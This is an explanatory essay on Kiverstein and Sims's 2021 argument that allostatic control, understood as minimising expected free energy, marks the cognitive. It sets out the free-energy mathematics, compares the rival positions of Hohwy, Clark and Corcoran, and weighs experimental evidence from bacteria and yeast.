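# Kiverstein and Sims on whether free-energy minimisation is the mark of the cognitive

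## The question and the free-energy principle

A mark of the cognitive is a principle that separates cognitive from non-cognitive causes of behaviour. Few people would doubt that a chess player's move has a cognitive cause and that a knee-jerk reflex does not. It is harder to decide about a bacterium that swims towards food or a root that grows away from salty soil. In *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, Kiverstein and Sims (2021) looked for a mark that would settle such cases. They drew on the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical account of what any self-organising system must do to persist. They proposed that the mark is allostatic control, which means acting to prevent an anticipated departure from the conditions an organism needs to stay alive. They argue that bacteria, yeast, slime moulds and plants meet this criterion and are therefore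 capable of cognition.

The philosophers Julian Kiverstein and Matthew Sims published the paper in *Biology & Philosophy* in April 2021, as part of a topical collection on the free-energy principle. At the time, Kiverstein worked at the University of Amsterdam and its medical centre, and Sims at the University of Edinburgh.

### Morgan's canon and the two errors

Kiverstein and Sims ask which causes of an organism's behaviour are cognitive, and when in the evolution of life such causes first appeared. Answering the second question requires some view of what counts as cognitive, so most of the paper is about that criterion.

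Comparative psychologists already have a rule of caution for this kind of judgement. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. If a dog could have learned to open a gate by trial and error, a psychologist who follows Morgan's canon will not credit it with understanding the latch. Kiverstein and Sims accept the rule and the worry behind it, that people overintellectualise animals by ascribing to them powers of reasoning they have no use for in the lives they lead.

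Kiverstein and Sims complain that the canon guards against overestimating an organism but not against underestimating it. A psychologist who relies on it too heavily will look for a simple, non-cognitive mechanism even where the behaviour is flexible enough to warrant a cognitive explanation. Kiverstein and Sims trace both errors to the habit of treating human thinking, reasoning and problem-solving as the model for all cognition. By that standard, a slime mould either fails at once or passes only because somebody has read human-like thoughts into it. They therefore demand a theoretical principle in place of intuition.

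Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs a mark of the cognitive. Andy Clark has suggested that we can rely on rough everyday intuitions about which patterns of behaviour indicate cognition. He has since gone further, calling "mind" and "cognition" "confusing and unstable terms" that a mature cognitive science should drop. Colin Allen's work suggests another way to manage without a definition, by calling "cognitive" whatever cognitive scientists happen to study. Kiverstein and Sims reply that neither policy helps with bacteria, because intuitions about them conflict and the dispute is over whether cognitive science should study them at all. They seem right that intuition cannot settle the contested cases, but a sceptic like Clark could grant this and still deny that there is anything to settle. Kiverstein and Sims simply disagree with him on that, holding that where cognition starts in evolution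 is a real and important question.

### Persistence, the attracting set and surprise

Friston proposed the free-energy principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and from the 2010s he and others extended it to physical systems in general (Ramstead, 2024, *The Free Energy Principle*). In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many biological theories concern what things must do in order to exist.

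The argument starts from how organisms persist. Wind scatters a cloud of smoke, but an animal in dangerous heat sweats, pants or moves into the shade, which keeps its body temperature within the range its metabolism can tolerate. Something that persists in this way spends nearly all its time in a small fraction of the states it could physically occupy, and it keeps returning to them while it stays alive. Friston calls these states the attracting set. For a human, they include a body temperature within about half a degree of 37 °C.

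Because the organism keeps returning to the same states, an observer can assign each state a probability, the chance of finding the organism in it at a random moment. Kiverstein and Sims apply this to sensory states, which for them include the states of a plant's light receptors. The surprise of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability under a model of the organism in its surroundings, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is a technical quantity, not a feeling. A state with probability 0.95 has a surprise of 0.05 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Surprise depends on the kind of organism. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) gives the example of a fish on dry land, whose sensory states are extremely surprising for a fish but quite ordinary for a land animal. (The paper also starts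 from Friston's principle, but it reserves cognition for a much smaller group of creatures.) An organism that keeps its average surprise low stays close to its attracting set, and so stays alive.

The claim that surviving organisms avoid surprising states is somewhat circular, because the probabilities that define surprise come from the states in which surviving organisms are found. Friston and colleagues concede this, describing the principle as "(almost) tautological" and, taken as mathematics, unfalsifiable. Ramstead compares it in this respect to calculus. Researchers can, however, test a particular model of a particular system that they have built using the principle. For Kiverstein and Sims, this means that experiments on bacteria cannot confirm the principle itself and can only test whether bacteria do the specific thing that the proposed criterion requires.

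### Variational free energy

Minimising surprise sounds like a recipe an organism could follow, except that it has no way of working out the quantity. To find the probability of one sensory state it would have to consider every hidden condition of the world that might have produced that state, weight each by its own probability, and add up the results. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* illustrates the difficulty with a citrus aroma, whose overall probability depends on every combination of grape, region, winemaking technique and chemistry. Twenty yes-or-no factors already give more than a million combinations. Friston's way round the problem is to substitute a quantity that can be computed and that is never smaller than surprise. This is variational free energy:

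F = KL[q(x) || p(x|y)] − ln p(y)

Here y is the sensory state that has occurred, and x is the hidden states of the world that might have caused it. The distribution q(x) is the organism's current estimate of those hidden states. The literature calls it a "belief", though Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, note that the word need not carry its ordinary cognitive sense. The posterior p(x|y) is the correct estimate, given by Bayes' rule once y is known. The last term, −ln p(y), is the surprise of y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the sum, over all x, of q(x) times the logarithm of q(x)/p(x|y). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so F can equal surprise but never fall below it.

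Both p(x|y) and p(y) come from the generative model, a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over hidden states of the world and the sensory states they cause. It combines the prior probability of each hidden state, p(x), with the probability of each sensory state given a hidden state, p(y|x).

The following example, which is not taken from the paper, illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose that two hidden states, food nearby and no food nearby, are equally likely. The first produces a certain chemical signal with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.2. If the signal arrives, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the correct posterior is 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food. An organism that leaves its belief at 50/50 has a divergence of 0.223 from that posterior, so F = 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. Moving the belief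 to 80/20 removes the divergence and lowers F to 0.693. With these numbers, becoming completely certain that food is near gives F = 0.916, the same as not updating.

As written, the formula contains p(y), which the organism cannot calculate. But F also equals the average, under q(x), of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y), which requires only the belief, the sensory state and the generative model. The organism can therefore lower F step by step without calculating p(y). This is the reason for preferring F to other upper bounds on surprise, such as surprise plus any positive number. The case for a substitute looks weaker for the simplest organisms. Surprise takes one line to compute in the example just given, and the calculation may not be much longer for a bacterium that tracks a single chemical gradient.

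Revising the belief can lower F only to 0.693. To lower it further, the organism has to act so that it receives a less surprising sensory state. It can change the world or its own position in it; Corcoran and colleagues give the example of switching off a bright light or turning away from it. Active inference is the theory of how organisms realise the free-energy principle through perception (revising beliefs) and action. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a system can behave in a way that minimises free energy without carrying out the calculation, and Kiverstein and Sims hold that an organism need not encode a generative model in a nervous system. On their view, the organism is itself a model of its surroundings, in that its biological organisation complements their structure.

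### Expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns a sensory state that has already occurred. An organism choosing what to do next has no such state to work from, and active inference theorists use a different quantity for the purpose. They call a possible course of action a policy, and they score each policy by its expected free energy, G, based on the outcomes predicted if the organism follows it. In the symbols used above, the version that van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, set out is:

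G(π) = KL[q(y|π) || p_C(y)] + E[H[p(y|x)]]

The policy is π, and q(y|π) is the distribution of sensory states predicted under it. p_C(y) describes the sensory states that the organism "prefers", with more probability on the more preferred ones. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes lie from the preferred ones. The second term, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the organism would remain about its sensory state even if it knew the hidden state. H is the entropy, or average surprise, for a given hidden state, and E averages this over the hidden states predicted under the policy. Lower values of both terms are better.

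The second example is also an illustration that does not come from the paper. Each hidden state produces exactly one sensory state, so ambiguity is zero and only risk counts. An organism "prefers" to be within its viable range with probability 0.95 and outside it with probability 0.05. Conditions are about to worsen, and the organism will be in range with probability 0.5 if it waits and 0.9 if it acts now. The risk of waiting is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), about 0.83 nats. The risk of acting early is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), about 0.02 nats. Acting early therefore has the better score. In the scheme that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, however, the choice is probabilistic, with low-scoring policies more likely, and the organism would act early about 69 per cent of the time. Risk is lowest when the expected distribution matches the preferred one, not when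 time in range is as high as possible, so a policy that guaranteed staying in range would score 0.05, slightly worse than the policy that stays in range with probability 0.9.

Rearranging the same formula shows that a good policy is expected to bring preferred outcomes, information, or both. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a T-shaped maze in which a reward lies in one of the two arms and a cue elsewhere shows which. Going to the cue first yields no reward, but it turns a 50/50 belief about the reward's location into certainty. Minimising expected free energy can therefore favour exploring over taking an immediate gain.

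Corcoran and colleagues warn against conflating variational and expected free energy. Variational free energy depends on information about the past and present. Expected free energy arises only when a system compares policies, and depends on predictions about what each would bring. If Ramstead is right that the free-energy principle applies to rocks, minimising variational free energy cannot by itself be the mark of the cognitive. A criterion based on expected free energy is more demanding, because it involves the future consequences of action.

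The source of the "preferences" is also unsettled. Van Oostrum and colleagues treat p_C as given to the agent and separate from its generative model. Corcoran and colleagues, like Kiverstein and Sims, take the valued states to be those the organism expects to occupy, which are the states in its attracting set. That reading suits a bacterium because it doesn't require the bacterium to want anything.

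### Homeostasis and allostasis

Physiologists drew a similar contrast between present and future long before Friston. Walter Cannon introduced the term homeostasis in the 1920s for the way organisms keep internal conditions such as temperature, blood pressure and blood glucose within a steady range. Kiverstein and Sims use the word narrowly, for reflexes that bring a variable back after it has left its range. They acknowledge that some more recent accounts include learning and anticipation in homeostasis, so their sharp distinction between it and allostasis is partly a choice of vocabulary.

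Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the term allostasis, meaning "stability through change", in 1988 because they found the homeostatic account too reactive. Kiverstein and Sims take their definition from later work by Klaas Enno Stephan and colleagues, in which an organism uses predictions from a model to act before its vital variables leave their safe range. Kiverstein and Sims add that allostasis means choosing actions that minimise expected free energy, whereas homeostasis reduces free energy only after a variable has left its range.

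Their example is a hiker about to cross a hot desert. In the last village before the sand, the hiker finds water and fills the flasks, though not yet thirsty. This takes time and effort, and there is no deficit yet to correct. The hiker could instead wait for thirst and then search for water in the desert, where there may be none. Kiverstein and Sims remark in a note that thirst is itself an early warning, because it sets in before dehydration. In the desert, however, even that warning comes too late to be of much use. The hiker can picture the desert beforehand. Corcoran and colleagues think that comparing policies requires roughly that kind of ability, while Kiverstein and Sims think that an organism without a brain can compare policies without it.

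## Why Kiverstein and Sims choose allostatic control

Philosophers who accept the free-energy principle still disagree about where cognition begins. Kiverstein and Sims reach their criterion by rejecting three other positions. In their view, Jakob Hohwy attributes too much to bacteria, Andy Clark says too little about them, and a paper Hohwy wrote with Andrew Corcoran and Giovanni Pezzulo sets the standard for cognition too high.

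### Hohwy and Clark on the simplest organisms

Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, holds that any system that keeps its prediction errors low in the long run approximates Bayesian inference. A prediction error is the difference between the sensory state a model predicts and the one that occurs. He describes the process as inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. Organisms do this unconsciously, settling on the hypotheses that explain their sensory states most precisely, simply and accurately. Hohwy finds it plausible that the same process goes on in the human brain and in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, whose model differs only in having less temporal and causal depth. In *Quick’n’Lean or Slow and Rich?*, a 2019 chapter on Clark's work, he argues that predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input,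 needs rich internal representations of the world.

Kiverstein and Sims object that this breaks Morgan's canon, because it models a bacterium on a scientist choosing between theories. Most organisms, and most humans outside the laboratory, only need to act well enough to get by, and a process that guides such action differs from one that aims at true beliefs. They add that an organism can control its actions without any theory of what causes its sensory states. The charge is partly unfair. Hohwy claims only that unconscious processes approximate inference, and moving a belief about nearby food from 50/50 to 80/20 takes one line of arithmetic, which hardly requires a higher faculty. Their point about control seems stronger to the extent that a simple control process explains the behaviour, because hypotheses then add little to the explanation.

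Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, attributes generative models more sparingly, only to creatures whose brains learn explicit expectations and use them to predict sensory input from the top of a hierarchy down. Other organisms rely on quick processing that uses few resources, or on "genetically preconfigured responses to sensory perturbations". On this view, a modeller may find it useful to treat a fish's shape as if it embodied expectations about how water flows, but the shape is not literally a model of the water.

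Kiverstein and Sims grant that this avoids overintellectualising bacteria. They complain that Clark does not say whether preconfigured responses are cognitive, and that he would probably deny that the question matters. This complaint gives no reason to think Clark is wrong about generative models. Kiverstein and Sims need such a reason because they hold that organisms without neurons also have generative models. They look for it in the experiments on slime mould and other organisms.

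### Three model creatures

If inference were the mark of the cognitive, Hohwy's account would make every organism a cogniser. In their 2020 paper, Hohwy, Corcoran and Pezzulo avoid that result by requiring more than inference for cognition. They describe three imaginary creatures, loosely based on *E. coli*, whose generative models differ in what they can represent.

The minimal creature lives where nutrient is patchy. Its two policies are to run (swim straight on) and to tumble (turn at random and set off again). Its model has a fixed expectation that nutrient is plentiful around it. Each time it samples the chemicals at its surface, it compares the prediction error with the previous one. It runs if the error has shrunk and tumbles if the error has grown. This takes little computation and usually carries the creature towards food. But the creature cannot follow a trend over many samples,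 so a random dip in the signal can make it tumble out of a rich patch. It also keeps no map of where it has been. Corcoran and colleagues call it "locked in a perpetual present" and regard it as purely homeostatic.

The hierarchical creature has a second layer, which tracks how its sensory states change over time, and a roughly 24-hour internal clock. Suppose its surroundings cool every night and become more viscous, so that swimming takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra effort as a sign of poor foraging and tumbles more often. Over time it learns to associate a certain phase of its clock with high energy use, whatever it does. It then shifts its energy-intensive metabolic work to the warm hours and slows down in the evening even before the temperature drops. It also starts up at the usual hour on an unusually cold morning, because it treats one cold morning as noise.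 This creature is allostatic, since it prepares for conditions that have not arrived. It copes badly with sudden change, such as a move from a European winter to an Australasian summer, because it can only retune its model slowly.

The counterfactual creature can simulate what it would sense if it followed a given policy under conditions that do not currently hold. Suppose sunlight dries up the patches of nutrient. The creature simulates a sunny world and a dull one, finds that tumbling is riskier in the sunny one, and works out which is more like its surroundings. If it is the sunny world, the creature forages in the shade, where it puts up with a declining food supply and tumbles only when the food has nearly gone. It can also act purely to find out which world it is in, or keep a second policy ready in case the first fails. The hierarchical creature can adapt to a future its model predicts,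 but it cannot compare the futures that different actions would bring about.

Corcoran and colleagues call only the counterfactual creature cognitive, because it can detach itself from the present, while the hierarchical creature's representations always remain at least partly tied to its sensory input. They think this difference marks a real boundary in how organisms function. They dislike the term "proto-cognition" because it obscures that boundary, leaving unclear whether a proto-cognitive organism lacks some ingredient of cognition or just has less of it.

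They do not exclude brainless organisms by definition. *E. coli* would qualify if experiments showed that it seeks information to reduce ambiguity and plan where to swim next, but not if simple learning or signal integration could explain its behaviour. Corcoran and colleagues also considered matching the three creatures to real groups: bacteria, then fish and reptiles, then rodents, crows and primates. They dropped the idea because real bacteria are too capable, and suggest that every living thing may have some allostatic organisation.

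Kiverstein and Sims reply that the boundary is principled but unwarranted. It implies that an organism can learn, remember and decide without being a cogniser, which they regard as another overintellectualised standard. They expect cognition to shade gradually into simpler biological processes, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed. Their opponents, Corcoran and colleagues, lend them some support by remarking that if bacteria and plants genuinely learn, remember and make decisions, it seems that "only the staunchest of neuro-chauvinists" would deny them cognition. Yet Corcoran and colleagues conclude that an organism whose regulation requires forms of learning, memory and decision-making would not necessarily qualify. They could say that these words mean less when biologists apply them to bacteria, but they would then have to explain what the bacterial forms lack.

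The reply is less fair to the hierarchical creature, which Kiverstein and Sims describe as weighing the likely consequences of its actions and choosing the least risky. Corcoran and colleagues reserve that ability for the counterfactual creature. This matters because, in their original scheme, an organism can prepare for the future without comparing policies at all.

### The positive account

Kiverstein and Sims start from what Pamela Lyon named the biogenic view, which defines cognition from principles of biological organisation and looks first at the simplest organisms. The contrasting approach, which Lyon calls anthropogenic, starts from the human case. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, compare it to the pigments with which biologists colour a sample, because it brings a few features of cognition into sharp relief. From the biogenic starting point, the argument for allostatic control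 has five steps:

1. Cognition began with sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism adjusts what it does to what it senses in its niche.
2. To coordinate with its niche, an organism needs expectations about what it will sense if it acts. It does not need beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensory states.
3. An organism has to stay within its attracting set. It uses these expectations to anticipate departures from the set and to act before they happen, which is allostatic control.
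4. Selecting actions in this way amounts to minimising expected free energy.
5. Allostatic control therefore separates cognitive from non-cognitive causes of behaviour, and organisms that exercise it without a nervous system are capable of cognition.

Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken proposed in 2006 that cognition began with sensorimotor coordination, which they contrasted with metabolism. On their view, swimming towards sugar is a candidate for cognition, but digesting it is not. In a note, Kiverstein and Sims widen the notion to include biochemical behaviour as well as movement, provided that the behaviour belongs to the organism as a whole, because some of their examples are changes in respiration and gene activity. Widening it weakens the contrast with metabolism that made sensorimotor coordination an attractive starting point.

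They support the claim about expectations with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They conclude that the generative model is a control system that works without an inner executive. A good model has to balance accuracy against complexity, and they understand both in practical terms. An accurate model anticipates the sensory consequences of action well enough to keep the organism adapted. Complexity is low when the organism's skills fit the opportunities for action in its niche.

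Kiverstein and Sims also describe allostatic control as regulation by affect. An organism is concerned with staying alive, so when it anticipates a departure from its expected condition, it enters an affective state that moves it to approach or avoid something. They mean this to explain why a deviation matters to the organism itself and not only to somebody studying it. They do not claim that bacteria feel anything, since they use "affect" in a sense that leaves consciousness open. But if affect need not be conscious, it is hard to see what the word adds to the claim that anticipated deviations trigger corrective behaviour.

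Kiverstein and Sims illustrate the account with a plant on a seashore, an example from Paco Calvo and Friston. Too much salt in the soil harms the plant, and its roots must explore to find better ground. Growing roots takes time and energy, so the plant does better to steer away from salt it can anticipate than to wait until the salt is harming it. In their other cases too, they look for an organism that uses resources now, or puts up with some stress, to avoid a worse departure from its viable range later.

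### What it means for an organism to have a model

Philosophers disagree about what it means for an organism such as a plant to have a generative model. Hohwy, a realist, thinks that the internal states of organisms encode probabilistic beliefs about the world. Instrumentalists such as Thomas van Es reply that the model is the scientist's tool for predicting an organism that behaves as if it followed Bayes' rule. Kiverstein and Sims think that organisms really have generative models, but that they can have them without representing any probabilities. They read the free-energy principle as a claim about the organisation that any persisting organism must actually have, so anyone who accepts the principle is committed to generative models, which they call "non-negotiable". They say that the organism's internal dynamics "entail" the model, but admit that what this entailment involves is an open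 question.

The argument seems to establish less than Kiverstein and Sims want. It supports the claim that the organisation is real, but van Es could accept that and still insist that the probability distribution is the scientist's way of describing it. Complementing the structure of a niche also does not seem enough to make an organism a model of that niche, since a key complements its lock without being a model of it. Kiverstein and Sims could answer that a key does not anticipate anything, but then anticipation, rather than fit, would be what makes the organism a model.

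### Does the organism have to compare its options?

Corcoran and colleagues hold that agents in active inference explicitly evaluate policies by their expected free energy, which requires a model of each policy's consequences. If they are right, an organism that cannot simulate alternatives cannot minimise expected free energy in the relevant sense. Kiverstein and Sims deny that dealing with expected uncertainty takes such sophisticated reasoning. They cite a computer simulation of a swimming bacterium, and cases of gene regulation and growth that, they write, "can also be viewed as minimising expected free energy".

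"Viewed as" leaves two possibilities open. The organism might compare policies and pick one with a low score, or it might have a fixed rule that produces the same behaviour. In the earlier example, acting before conditions worsened had a much better score than waiting. If some cue warned of the change, an organism with the fixed rule "when the cue appears, act" would do the better thing, although nothing inside it corresponded to either score. If the early action became harmful, an organism that compares policies would drop it once its model included the new consequence, while one with a fixed rule would carry on until learning or natural selection had changed the rule.

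A horse grows its winter coat as day length changes, which Corcoran and colleagues treat as a physiological response and not a decision by the horse. A rabbit's daily rhythm may likewise balance food against the danger of predators, even if the rabbit cannot compare the two. One could say that such responses reflect trade-offs already made through natural selection.

Kiverstein and Sims often write as though the organism itself does the selecting. They describe plants, for instance, as "motivated by the outcomes of their behaviour". But their conclusion needs only the weaker claim, and Sims later spelled out something close to it in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, which describes anticipation with a rule. When one state of the environment regularly follows another, and the organism has learned this in its lifetime or its lineage has learned it over evolution, detecting the earlier state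 triggers behaviour suited to the later one. The rule is implicit in the organism's internal dynamics, and the organism follows it without comparing options.

On the weaker reading, Kiverstein and Sims are right that allostatic control does not require imagination. But the horse's coat also seems to have a cognitive cause, since growing it is a change in the whole animal that takes considerable energy and prepares it for cold weather to come. They might accept this, as they accept similar cases in plants, but many readers will conclude that the criterion is too broad. A mark of the cognitive is also supposed to distinguish cognitive causes of behaviour from other causes. On the weaker reading, the rule causes the behaviour, and expected free energy describes what the behaviour achieves. The stronger reading avoids both problems, but it requires evidence that bacteria and plants compare policies.

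### Degrees of anticipation

Sims wrote his later paper in reply to the philosopher Fred Adams, who restricts cognition to states with conceptual content. A person who senses that a room is getting warmer also senses, whether she knows it or not, that its air molecules are gaining energy. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams counts a state as cognitive only if it is as specific as such a thought.

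Sims agrees with Adams that the mark of the cognitive is intentionality, the property of being about something, but he holds that it comes in degrees, measured by how far ahead an organism's internal states are directed. A yeast that prepares to digest a new sugar up to 3.8 hours before its glucose runs out is near the weak end. Thoughts that reach months or years ahead and may never affect behaviour, such as the belief of somebody in Edinburgh that black widow spiders are poisonous, are at the strong end. He sees no sharp break between the ends, so he treats counterfactual reasoning as a late development of cognition rather than its beginning. Corcoran and colleagues allow that if they are wrong about the boundary, the better option would be a single dimension along which cognition shades off, and Sims's continuum is one such dimension.

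How far ahead an organism prepares is a poor measure of sophistication on its own. A horse's winter coat prepares it for conditions months away, while a rat choosing between the arms of a maze may be looking only seconds ahead, yet the rat's choice seems more sophisticated. Sims offers the measure as a heuristic and says that a complete account would need others, such as the format of the representations. If the rat is comparing the two arms, its choice differs from growing a coat because it uses the ability that Corcoran and colleagues chose as their boundary for cognition. One can therefore accept that cognition starts with simpler abilities and still think that they identified an important difference within it.

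### Life and cognition

Kiverstein and Sims agree with their opponents that life and cognition are distinct. But they also write that all organisms will possess capacities for allostatic control, given the self-organising dynamics the free-energy principle describes. They conclude that cognition may have been present at the beginning of life. If every living thing is a cogniser, one can fairly ask how life and cognition still differ.

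Maintaining oneself as an organism could be a different property from acting on anticipated deviations even if the two always occurred together, just as having equal sides is a different property from having equal angles, although every triangle with one has the other. The distinction also applies within a single organism, because the criterion classifies causes of behaviour rather than whole organisms. Sims makes this explicit when he writes that there is intentionality "only from allostasis up". Homeostatic processes that no anticipatory process governs are not cognitive, even if every organism has some cognitive processes.

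The 2021 paper is less clear about reflexes. In answer to a reviewer, Kiverstein and Sims place both reflex-like responses and allostatic control within sensorimotor coordination. Reflexes would be cognitive if sensorimotor coordination were the mark of the cognitive, but not if allostatic control is the mark. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better.

A more serious worry is that the universal claim makes the origin of cognition uninteresting. If allostatic control follows from what it is to be a self-organising organism, no experiment could show that cognition arose later than life. Kiverstein and Sims are more cautious elsewhere, writing that the strategy "may be found in a wide range of living systems". The cautious version has better support, and the experiments can test it.

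They are also cautious about the free-energy principle, writing that it strongly supports the biogenic view "even if it does not imply" it. This seems right, because the principle describes how organisms persist and does not define cognition. Their criterion also depends on two further claims, that cognition is a biological function that helps an organism live in its niche and that it begins with anticipation. A reader could reject either claim and still accept all of the mathematics. The answer to the question in their title is therefore a qualified yes. The organism has to act before a deviation occurs, in a way that minimises expected free energy. Minimising free energy is not enough, because a reflex that corrects a deviation also does that. Even with this requirement, they conclude only that allostatic control "may prove to be the mark of the cognitive".

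## The evidence from bacteria, yeast, slime mould and plants

Kiverstein and Sims use a computer simulation and experiments on four organisms to support their claim that organisms without brains minimise expected free energy. The simulation is about learning within one lifetime, but most of the experiments are about inherited responses, so the simulation is of limited help in explaining them.

### Learning in a simulated bacterium

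Tschantz, Seth and Buckley simulated agents that have to find the source of a chemical. At each step, an agent detects whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It then either runs one unit forward or tumbles into a random new direction. Each agent starts with a randomly set model of how running and tumbling affect the gradient and has to improve it from experience.

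The agents differed in how they chose actions while learning. Goal-directed agents took the action they expected to lead to a rising gradient. Information-seeking agents took the action from which they expected to learn most about their own model. Others pursued both aims by minimising expected free energy, and a last group acted at random. Tschantz and colleagues then placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps to get there using the model it had learned. Here every agent chose its actions by expected free energy, so any difference in performance came from the models.

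Agents that minimised expected free energy while learning needed the least experience to learn to approach the source. Their models were less accurate overall than those of the information-seeking and random agents, because they had learned a lot about running up a gradient and little about anything else. This fits Kiverstein and Sims's view that a good model guides action and need not represent the world accurately.

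The purely goal-directed agents did worst. Even after 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of them had models that produced no chemotaxis (movement along a chemical gradient), while the models of all the other agents produced some. In one failed case, the model wrongly predicted that tumbling was the better way to stay in a rising gradient, so the agent kept tumbling and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". When they gave a similarly bad model to an agent that minimised expected free energy, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. It then tried running, and its model soon improved.

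Kiverstein and Sims conclude that learning an action-oriented model "already requires minimising expected free energy". The random agents count against "requires", because they all escaped bad bootstraps too, though they learned more slowly. Tschantz and colleagues expect random exploration to do much worse in complex environments. This is plausible, but the simulated environment was simple.

The simulation is also weak evidence about real bacteria. Its agents explicitly calculate expected free energy because the programmers wrote that calculation into them. Their success shows that this is a good way to learn, but it doesn't show that bacteria do it, and Tschantz and colleagues say they do not offer the model as biologically realistic. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, which also applies active inference to bacteria, treats a bacterium's priors as preset by evolution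 and encoded in its genome. A bacterium that inherits a working rule for when to run and when to tumble does not have to learn one, so it does not face the problem of bad bootstraps.

### Warmth as a warning of low oxygen

When an animal swallows a bacterium, the bacterium warms almost at once and runs short of oxygen somewhat later, as it moves into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, asked whether *E. coli* uses the warmth as a cue for the loss of oxygen. A bacterium that anticipates the loss should turn down its genes for aerobic respiration when it warms, even if oxygen is plentiful, whereas one that only corrects deviations should turn them down when oxygen falls.

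The researchers grew the bacteria in bioreactors, where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. When they raised the temperature from 25 to 37 °C while holding dissolved oxygen at 18 per cent, the bacteria turned down genes for aerobic respiration and turned up genes for an enzyme suited to low oxygen. Across the genome, the response to an oxygen drop correlated with the response to warming (r = 0.39). It hardly correlated with the responses to ultraviolet light (−0.06) or osmotic stress (0.11), so a general stress reaction is an unlikely explanation.

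A fixed biochemical constraint might still explain why the two responses go together. To test this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues evolved *E. coli* under reversed conditions, in which oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half. The link between the two responses also weakened, too quickly for it to be a fixed constraint. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between them was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. At 44 minutes it was 0.39 and 0.06.

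Kiverstein and Sims interpret this as allostatic control, because the bacterium gives up some aerobic respiration while oxygen is still available and so is prepared when the oxygen runs out. Kiverstein and Sims overstate the result in places. They write that the evolved bacteria learnt not to repress aerobic respiration, but Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe the decoupling as partial, and they measured the activity of respiratory genes, not respiration itself. Kiverstein and Sims also say that a bacterium that fails to adapt to the drop in oxygen dies. Tagkopoulos and colleagues argue only that early preparation helps it compete, because it wastes fewer resources on machinery it no longer needs and loses less time building the replacement.

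The link also runs in the other direction, since a drop in oxygen turned on the heat-shock genes. A bacterium entering the gut is already warm by the time oxygen falls, so this response can't anticipate the warming. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* also uses the two signals together to confirm where it is. Part of the pattern therefore seems to be about the bacterium's current surroundings, though the response to warming still comes before oxygen falls.

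### Yeast and the order of stresses

A link that runs mainly one way, from the earlier event to the later, would be better evidence of anticipation. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues reported one in yeast in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009). Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), describes the experiments in detail. In wine-making, fermentation heats the yeast and surrounds it with alcohol. When the glucose runs out, the yeast switches to respiration, which produces reactive oxygen molecules that damage the cell (oxidative stress).

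Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild dose of one stress and then a severe dose of another, and compared its survival with that of yeast given only the severe dose. Mild heat improved survival of severe oxidative stress about 46-fold, but mild oxidative stress improved survival of severe heat only 1.5-fold. Mild alcohol stress improved survival of severe oxidative stress 29-fold, while mild oxidative stress cut survival of severe alcohol stress to less than a tenth. Heat and alcohol, which both occur during fermentation, protected against each other about equally (four-fold and three-fold).

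In yeast, heat turned on a group of about 300 genes that are also active under oxidative stress. Mitchell tested 29 strains, each lacking one gene from the group. About 65 per cent of them survived oxidative stress less well than normal yeast, and none was significantly worse at surviving heat. Yeast therefore seems to turn these genes on during heat because oxidative stress usually follows. Kiverstein and Sims describe this as an investment in long-term homeostasis. The deletion experiment shows that yeast can do without these genes in the heat, but it doesn't show that turning them on puts the yeast at a disadvantage.

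Mitchell has better evidence from *E. coli* that an early response can have disadvantages. The bacteria meet lactose before maltose as they pass through the gut. Lactose turned on the genes for digesting maltose to roughly a third of their full activity, while maltose did not turn on the lactose genes. Populations grown on lactose first were about 4 per cent larger after a period on maltose, compared with 1 per cent in a control without maltose. Galactose and sucrose gave no such advantage. In three lines that had lived on lactose without maltose for 500 generations, the early response had become much weaker, although the bacteria still digested maltose normally. The same change in three lines suggests that selection removed a response that had become only a disadvantage.

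Mitchell explains early preparation with a model of growth rates. Preparing early is an advantage if the second condition follows the first reliably enough, and after a suitable delay, for cells to gain more growth than they lose by preparing, counting the times when the second condition doesn't follow. Natural selection determines over many generations whether cells prepare early, and the model doesn't use expected free energy. Kiverstein and Sims can redescribe the behaviour in their own terms, but the measurements don't favour their description over Mitchell's.

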